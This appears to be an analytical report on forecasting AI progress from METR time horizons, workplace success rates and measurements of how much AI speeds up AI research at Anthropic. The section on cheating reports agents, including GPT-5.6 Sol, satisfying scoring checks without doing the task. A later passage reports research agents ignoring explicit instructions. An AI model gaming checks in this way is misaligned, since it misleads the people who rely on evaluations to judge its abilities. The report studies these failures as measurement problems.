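To grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, the horizon has to double 3.4 times. That takes 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 24 months at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. The table below counts from April 2026 and uses exactly 16 hours as Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. The 80% rows start from four hours, Naam's value for the same model.

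| Milestone | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | 5.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Working year, 80% success | 9.0 | Late 2028 | Mid-2031 |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Both dates in the top row are before mid-2028.

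The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours is a lower bound. Naam cites Todd's estimate, derived from an index of general capability, that the strongest models available in autumn 2026 can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. From that level, models would need two to two and a half doublings to reach tasks of a working month, which they would do in summer 2027 at the fast rate and early 2028 at the slow one. Using Todd's estimate therefore changes the forecast very little.

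The choice of milestone matters far more. Requiring year-long tasks instead of month-long ones adds 3.6 doublings, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two. With the same data and growth rate, someone who thinks an Automated Coder needs only month-long tasks at 50% success gets spring 2027, while someone who wants year-long tasks at 80% gets late 2028. METR's results don't show which of them is right. The AI Futures Project admits that it doesn't know what task length corresponds to this milestone, so every date in the table is in doubt.

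The forecast also depends on whose working month the milestone refers to. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. On that evidence, a task that takes a newcomer a month could take someone who knows the code one to four days. A forecaster who means an insider's month would need to add two to four doublings, or roughly 8 to 15 months at the fast rate.

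All these dates assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. Growth could be faster than exponential, either because AI speeds up its own development or because longer tasks eventually stop requiring new skills. An agent that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month after 11 months instead of 12, and a working year after 19 months instead of 25. It passes every finite length within 36 months. The one-month difference at the first milestone would be too small to measure, so much of the warning time would have passed before the data showed which curve was right.

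*AI 2027* used a faster-than-exponential curve of this kind. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for GPT-5, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that this was strong evidence against the scenario's curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only months behind the curve. The commenter was right to expect a miss in 2025, but a delay of a few months was weak evidence about the curve's shape.

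### Where the measurement breaks down

To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set, which left few tasks to set an upper limit on the estimate. The model's interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, more than a year of growth at the fast rate. Its lower end is below the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, so on this measurement alone there might have been no progress between the two models.

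The human times are also weak for the longest tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole set lack a valid measured time. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR timed so few people, and people so closely connected to it, that the graph shows almost nothing of substance.

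The first part of that complaint has merit, but a later reanalysis suggests that it affects the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the task lengths are wrong by the same factor, the trend line shifts up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 would still shift the date of a milestone by about four months at the fast rate and eight at the slow one.

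METR measures how long tasks take humans by averaging only the successful attempts. In the 2025 paper, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on the sets that contain the longer tasks. People who gave up would probably have needed longer, so the recorded times are too short. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28–47%, equal to one or two months of growth at the fast rate. He lacked the data to test for another possible bias, which could change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional, and true growth is faster than the graph shows.

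METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models covered most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1, which reached about 40 minutes, in December 2024. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may therefore come from using task length as the scale, which is a reason to put some weight on doubling times longer than 3.6 months. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to METR's assumption, but nobody knows whether that holds for tasks that take months.

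Cheating can distort the results more than any of these problems. An agent may find a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by exploiting an error in the checks. METR removed or rewrote some tasks for Time Horizon 1.1 because they were easy to cheat on, but more capable models find more ways to cheat. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

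The 11-hour and 270-hour figures differ by 4.6 doublings, so the choice of scoring method changes the estimate by the equivalent of 17 months of progress at the fast rate, or 32 months at the slow one. METR did not regard the figures as robust. The highest is the least useful for forecasting timelines, because a run that fools the checker is no evidence that the model could have done the work. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had not been there. A forecaster can reasonably place GPT-5.6 Sol between 11 and 71 hours, but that range is too wide to show whether it was better or worse than Claude Mythos Preview.

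### Which readings should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the time horizon is now 16 hours and is equally likely to double every 3.6 months or every 7 months. After six months, the horizon would be 51 hours at the fast rate and 29 at the slow rate. If measurements are as noisy as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a reading of 51 hours is only about 1.4 times as probable under the fast rate, so her probability for that rate should rise from 50% to 59%. After a year, the horizon would be 161 hours at the fast rate and 52 at the slow rate. A reading of 161 hours would then have a likelihood ratio of about 4, which should raise her probability from 50% to 81%. Forecasters should therefore update very little on a single new model released a few months after the last one, even if its measured horizon is long.

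Comparisons between models on the same set of tasks are more reliable than those intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues found that errors are highly correlated between models, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's measured horizon. They were therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon.

A METR researcher gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. When she made her forecasts for 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she found her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate could not justify a large revision alone, because its confidence interval was wide. In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours or more, close to what the old trend implied for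 December, which was good reason to abandon a seven-month doubling time.

Someone still using that doubling time has reason to move their forecast earlier, because the November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. Someone who relied on the original curve in *AI 2027* should move their forecast later because, as Naam recalls, that curve had agents doing months-long tasks by now. A forecaster who already expected a doubling every four months has little reason to update. If the milestone requires agents that work unsupervised, a rising 80% horizon should count for more than a rising 50% horizon.

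Two or more leading models in a row falling below the seven-month line would be evidence for later dates, provided the task set still contains plenty of tasks they fail. If the best models can already complete nearly all the tasks, a flat stretch would show only that METR needs harder ones. A gap in the series is even weaker evidence, because METR lacks the capacity to test every release and may skip some entirely, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results.

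Even an accurate time horizon can only indicate when agents will be able to do tasks like METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated a 46% success rate in October on OpenAI's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Forecasters who care about AI research should therefore discount a long horizon on METR's tasks until they know how much of it carries over to research.

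## Whether test results carry over to real work

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks should finish about 80% of the tasks that take a person three hours, if its success rate falls with task length at the typical rate. OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's own tasks of two to four hours. Part of the difference may come from how the two organisations measure task length. The rest suggests that agents do better in tests than at work. A forecaster predicting when something will happen outside the tests has to judge how large this gap is and whether it is growing.

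### What automatic scoring leaves out

A program can grade a task only if someone has first defined success precisely, and defining it is often a large part of the job. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, goals may shift, and people may disagree about whether the work was good. A test task also comes with everything the agent needs to complete it, whereas an employee's task may depend on a decision that a colleague never wrote down.

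METR acknowledged several such differences in its original paper. According to the list Witkin quotes, the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, rarely require economical use of a limited resource, and rarely punish mistakes. An agent that overwrites the wrong file in a test ruins at most one run, but the same mistake in a company's training system could set several people back a week.

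Feedback also comes faster in tests. An agent repairing a program can run it, read the error and try again within seconds, but a researcher who chooses a new research direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. The tasks that are easiest to train on are therefore also the easiest to score, so test scores may keep rising faster than performance at other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR, discussing its study of Anthropic, warned that the company's index of progress covers easily verified tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

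The same reasoning implies that agents should beat their measured horizons on jobs with even clearer instructions than METR's tasks, and they have. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes agents in February 2026 writing a web browser and a C compiler and porting a very large game, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than the agents' time horizons would have suggested. A C compiler has a published standard and plenty of existing programs to test it on, so the agent always has a clear target. The same model can therefore manage months of work on a tightly specified project and still fail at a vague request that an experienced colleague would handle in a morning.

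### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents in their ordinary work. An AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and the company grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably raised the success rates, because agents do worst on work without a clear outcome. People had also stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

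OpenAI's November report counts tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate also varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI updated its method in November, so the September figures are not directly comparable with the later ones. The table combines the company's examples with two figures from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

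| Task | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of the spread, since checking on a training run could take less time than writing serving software. But the two lowest figures in the table are for building software, the work that matters most for an Automated Coder (AC).

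Low success rates on single steps compound when nobody corrects the failures. If an experiment requires an agent to build an environment, launch a training run and monitor it, and the steps succeed independently at the rates in the table, the agent will complete all three only 8% of the time. A researcher who repairs each failed step can still save a lot of time by using the agent, so agents may speed up research considerably even while they are far from able to do it alone.

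OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could bias the trend in either direction. The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and send them more of it, and fall if they come to trust agents with harder work. The company reported in September that longer and higher-level tasks were becoming more common, which suggests that researchers were delegating harder work, though this may not be true among tasks of the same length. Researchers may also be less careful about what they ask for. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once, which makes it easier to try requests they wouldn't give to a busy colleague.

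### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, is the most direct attempt to compare these data with the test results. Naam calculates that agents have an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes on real tasks at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Google published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

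Naam then estimates how long the horizons would be on METR's tasks, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Among the models that METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimated horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the real ones. The curve in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high by the same comparison. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the scenario implied.

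Naam is probably right that agents do worse at work than in tests, but a factor of 33 likely overstates the difference. METR times people who are new to the code, and experts in the field are faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten but replies that the gaps are larger. Dividing 33 by 10 leaves a factor of 3.3, which is less than two doublings. Using Kwa and colleagues' range of 5 to 18 for people who know the code leaves a factor of between 2 and 7. This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates refer to the time its own experts would need. The September report mentions only the time "a human" would take, and if that means an outsider, the full gap remains.

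The benchmark side of the comparison is also an extrapolation. The gaps are 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google when measured against the four hours that Naam takes from METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam has good reason to use higher figures, because models have improved since the spring, but every five points of error in the index would double or halve his result.

Impossible requests lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, because an 80% standard leaves so little room for failure. If one request in ten had no solution, and success fell with task length at the rate typical of METR's tests, the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of 2.2 and the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.3. Naam adjusts for the problem and says the uncertainty leaves his overall conclusions much the same. A comparison with people would help, but nobody has measured how many of the OpenAI requests a human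 engineer would complete without asking a question. The professionals whom METR timed on its longer tasks succeeded in only about half of their attempts. If a good engineer would complete 75% of the requests, then 80% is too strict a standard for deciding when agents can replace engineers.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's claim about growth matters more for timelines than the size of the gap, but the evidence for it is weaker. A rough check is to put OpenAI's success rates into METR's formula, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoint of each range). The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, doubling every 19 months.

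The second result fits Naam's account well but is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes and a doubling time of about six months. A worse result should not imply faster progress, but it does here because the calculation extrapolates to tasks much shorter than any in the data. Naam had a longer series, but an 80% horizon of a few minutes still depends on success rates for very short tasks, where a vague request or a broken tool can easily decide the outcome.

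The rise at 50% holds up better. If success rates fall with task length at METR's typical rate in both months, the two groups of tasks imply doubling times of 4 and 3.3 months, close to the 3.6 months METR reported in November. On these data, the length of tasks that agents complete half the time is growing about as fast on the job as in tests, or somewhat more slowly. Any milestone that requires agents to work unsupervised depends on their reliability, and it is still unclear whether that is improving at the same pace.

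Naam criticises METR and *AI 2027*, but he credits both with recognising that benchmark times could differ a good deal from working times. His argument therefore applies most strongly to readers who took the hours on the graph literally.

### Tests of judgement and professional work

METR has also begun to test what its original tasks left out. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored these evaluations and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

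These results support the view that judgement lags behind coding, but they are hard to use for estimating a date. A score of zero could mean that models are years from designing a useful evaluation or that they narrowly missed the standard. It also gives no growth rate to extrapolate. The philosophy task at least has a human score to compare models with. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Anyone who shared his expectation has little reason to update on the first results. It would be more informative if models designed several useful evaluations in the next round.

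AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a trial closer to a whole research project. A Princeton team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of credits and computing power, and six days to work. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents' logs record several failures of judgement. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course afterwards. When an AI reviewing tool found problems in their work, they added caveats instead of trying another approach. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a limit on length, though this is more a failure of reliability than of taste. Two papers are a small sample, and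 AI as Normal Technology concedes that the reviewers knew they were reading AI-generated work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, such preferences don't explain why the agents finished with more than half of their credits unspent while their main line of research was failing.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) extends the question to other professions. It tests agents in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law, finance, biology and AI research. The researchers worked with 14 specialist firms on the test. They chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most money soonest, and left out large industries such as government and insurance. The best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

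The test's makers wanted tasks that today's best models mostly fail, and they needed specialists to make sure the tasks were hard for the right reasons. A low score was therefore close to guaranteed, and the 12% result does not mean that AI can do 12% of valuable professional work. Safety filters further lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, where refusals reflect what a company permits rather than what its model can do. Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking without those three fields, which is better for judging ability.

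Growth in the GDPx score should be more informative than its first value, but it will need careful interpretation because specialist firms that build test tasks often also build training tasks for AI companies. If a company buys practice material similar to the test, its models' scores could jump without the models getting much better at law or chip design in general. Gains in several fields at once, by models from several companies, would be stronger evidence than one model's jump in one field.

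### What a constant or widening gap does to a date

If agents' horizons at work are shorter than their horizons in tests by a constant factor, the gap delays a milestone by a fixed amount, which is the time horizons take to grow by that factor. A 33-fold gap takes five doublings to close, which adds 18 months to the forecast at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or 35 months at one every seven. If expert timing accounts for a factor of ten, the remaining 3.3-fold gap adds only six months at the faster rate. Some forecasters already require a very long benchmark horizon for AC because they expect real work to be messier, so adding this delay to their forecasts would count it twice.

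A widening gap is worse for early forecasts, because the delay it causes keeps growing. The table shows when agents would complete 80% of tasks that take a working month (167 hours), starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026 and assuming that horizons on METR's tasks keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Doubling time on real work | Gap a year later | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
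| 3.6 months | 33 | Mid-2029 |
| 7 months | About 100 | Spring 2032 |
| 12 months | About 170 | Early 2036 |
| 19 months | About 210 | Mid-2041 |

The first and last rows are 12 years apart, although both start from the same horizon today. If the lower rows are right, METR's graph could keep rising as it has without bringing real month-long projects much closer, and a forecaster would have to extrapolate from workplace data instead. OpenAI's figures at 50% success favour the upper rows. The 19-month rate comes from the fragile calculation at 80% success, so it deserves some probability but shouldn't determine a forecaster's median.

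OpenAI's next figures could help narrow the range if the company keeps the same method. If the 50% horizon on real work starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, agents should complete about 54% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by April 2027, compared with about 40% if it doubles once a year. A similar rise in the success rate for inference and serving code would be harder to attribute to researchers delegating easier tasks.

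## How much AI speeds up AI research

Uplift is how many times faster people do a given kind of work with AI assistance, including work in which they still have to correct the AI. An uplift of 1x means the AI makes no difference to speed, and 2x means the work takes half as long.

Most indicators record how capable AI has become, but the amount AI speeds up AI research also affects how fast AI will improve. If a milestone needs two more years of research at the old pace, it is one year away with a steady 2x speed-up. If better models raise the speed-up from 2x to 4x over that year, it is less than nine months away. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on what else limits research, and those limits are still poorly measured.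 Clark (2026) calls the field very early in *Import AI 443* and asks for more indicators.

### Share of code, individual uplift, research speed and capability growth

Claims that AI is speeding up AI research can refer to four different quantities, which can differ widely, as Anthropic's figures for 2026 show. The figure for the share of code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company gave its view of its overall research speed in its August risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises. The other two figures come from METR's November assessment.

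| Quantity | What it measures | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code | How much of the new code AI writes | Over 80% in May |
| Individual uplift | How much faster one person works with AI | About 12x in October, by staff members' own estimates |
| Research speed | How much faster the company's research goes with AI than without | Less than 2x in August, in the company's judgement |
| Rate of capability gain | How much faster new models improve than earlier ones did | 1.9x since October 2025 |

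An AI can write most of a company's code without saving much time if people have to check every line, or if much of the code is for things that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build. Individual uplift may not speed up the company either. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and the other half on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. Her total speed-up is then:

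total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up of that share)

If a researcher spends half her time coding and AI doubles her coding speed, she works 1.33 times as fast overall. If AI makes her coding ten times as fast, she works 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she would work only twice as fast, because the rest of her work would take as long as before. The economists Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit overall output in this way "weak links". In their model of economic growth, automation speeds up growth remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do hold back output even after machines have taken over most of the others.

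The 2x limit assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work. If writing code takes little time, she might run five quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, allowed for this kind of shift when estimating uplift from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. A commenter on Kwa's post points out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work took half the time, code output could not have more than doubled. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are using more code for each result.

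Economists often model partial substitution with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here raises coding and other work each to a power and multiplies the results. If the two have equal weight, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Every model Kwa tried gave an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI writes most of it, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Code volume is a reason to doubt that uplift is close to 1x, but it isn't enough to tell whether uplift is 2x or 4x.

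### Trials and surveys

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomize when people may use it. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

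That result is now too old to indicate current uplift, since the tools are much better. It remains the best evidence on how far people can misjudge their own speed. The developers thought they were working at about 1.25x their speed without AI, but they were actually working at 0.84x, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If people who report a 2x speedup are making the same error, their true speedup would be about 1.3x.

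METR's later trial estimated uplift at between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study that would sometimes forbid them from using it. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more useful, so randomised trials may become harder to run as their results become more important.

Surveys can estimate AI's effect while people keep using it, but they rely on respondents' judgement. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers in the spring and asked separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4x to 2x as much value, depending on the question. This gap may arise because people use AI most for less important tasks, or do extra work that adds little. On the value question that covered several years, the median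 was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

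The 12x figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

Respondents may also mean different things by "12 times". Cotra describes a 10x uplift as each researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world. This is more useful than having ten colleagues, who would have to divide the work and wait for one another. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog adds that asking how much AI speeds up current work leaves out how AI changes which work a company chooses to do.

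These surveys are more useful for measuring growth in uplift than its level. If staff always overstate the extra speed they get from AI by the same factor, the error cancels out when one survey is compared with the next. It doesn't cancel out if each new model makes staff more enthusiastic, or if the later survey reaches only the heaviest users, as the October one may have.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

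Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, put the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude rates its own work could affect every figure in the series. The share can also rise because AI takes on easy work that nobody did before.

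If Claude led 26% of the work and this saved people all the time they used to spend on it, the bottleneck formula gives a total speed-up of only 1.35x. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the other 74%. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of help, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more. The index therefore misses much of the current effect, but may become more informative as AI does more research by itself.

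thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. With only a few months of data, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. The staff's description of AI as mainly an assistant in October fits the S-curve badly, so Todd's slower dates are more plausible. Even then, the last part of the work matters most. If AI takes over 90% of the work and people do the other 10% as slowly as before, research speeds up tenfold, but at 99% it would speed up a hundredfold.

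### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the only deep outside study of a leading AI company's research speed. METR had access to internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It examined benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers, surveys and the efficiency of training methods, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also declined a few of METR's data requests.

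METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate relies partly on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's calculation without the newest models, in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7x. thezvi argues that the internal models also rule out the less dramatic reading that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic had measured Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. Its next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only one point above the trend.

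Whether progress jumps ahead once or stays faster has a large effect on dates. If a milestone was 24 months away at the old rate, it would be 19 months away after a single five-month jump, but fewer than 13 months away if progress stayed 1.9x as fast.

The confidence interval also understates the uncertainty, because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Lorica reports that METR's estimates run from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. They fall to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies, possibly because Anthropic was behind its rivals during the earlier period and has since caught up, partly by using ideas that others had already found. METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated gains in practical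 usefulness.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025 but would not explain why it has lasted. METR's detailed reasons for the 80% are not public, because Anthropic used its right to redact the report to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative.

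Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He agreed that AI is accelerating the company's research but found it hard to say by how much.

The public therefore has to treat the 80% figure more as expert testimony than as a result it can check. The testimony is credible partly because METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration,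 so the company had not exaggerated it in public. But METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to interpret the redacted evidence, and members of METR's team disagreed with each other. A forecaster should put more weight on the finding that Anthropic is moving faster than on the claim that AI accounts for 80% of the change.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

More spending, rather than AI, is the obvious alternative explanation for an acceleration in model improvement, but it works only if spending grows at an increasing rate or goes to something more productive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. If spending had always grown fourfold a year and each fourfold increase bought the same improvement, models would improve at a constant rate.

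METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation but, as Tadepalli objects, not faster growth in experimental compute. If the growth rate of experimental compute had doubled, Greenblatt's figure implies that this alone would have sped up progress by 1.24x. That would leave about 1.5x of the 1.9x acceleration (1.9 / 1.24) for everything else, including AI. On these figures, spending could account for a good part of the acceleration but not most of it.

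A change in training methods is another possibility, because one has caused an acceleration before. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that progress on three had sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts at writing code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on that setting.

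The same thing could be happening at Anthropic. AECI concentrates on easily checked tasks, so a better training method could raise the scores faster than it improves other abilities. The faster pace that began with reasoning models lasted well over a year, which weakens the argument that only AI could sustain an acceleration for that long. METR saw internal data on training methods and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't tell how strongly those data supported that conclusion.

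METR (2026) explains why it is hard to tell from outside AI companies how much AI speeds up AI research. Attributing progress to AI requires separate estimates of what human researchers and computing power contributed, and faster progress becomes visible only after a company has built the improvements into a model. AI has also made some impressive discoveries in AI research, but people publish its successes far more often than its failures.

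### From uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift as its preferred way to forecast an Automated Coder (AC). Its simplest model assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed AI provides, grows exponentially:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2x, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20x at AC. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and would put AC in May 2028. Starting instead from 1.2x, the top of the range from METR's later trial, would take 6.6 doublings, or about 33 months, and would put AC in spring 2029.

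The table gives the months to AC for several starting points. The project estimated the 3.5-month doubling time from Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of the trend. A seven-month doubling time matches the growth that METR's survey respondents reported between March 2025 and March 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
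|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x (bottom of METR's later trial) | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2x (top of METR's later trial) | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2x (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4x (Anthropic staff, April) | 9 | 13 | 19 |

The uplift that corresponds to AC matters much less. The project's full model has a median of 32x, and using that instead of 20x adds only three and a half months at Kokotajlo's doubling time. Uplift has an advantage here over the time horizon, since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AC, but present uplift is very hard to measure.

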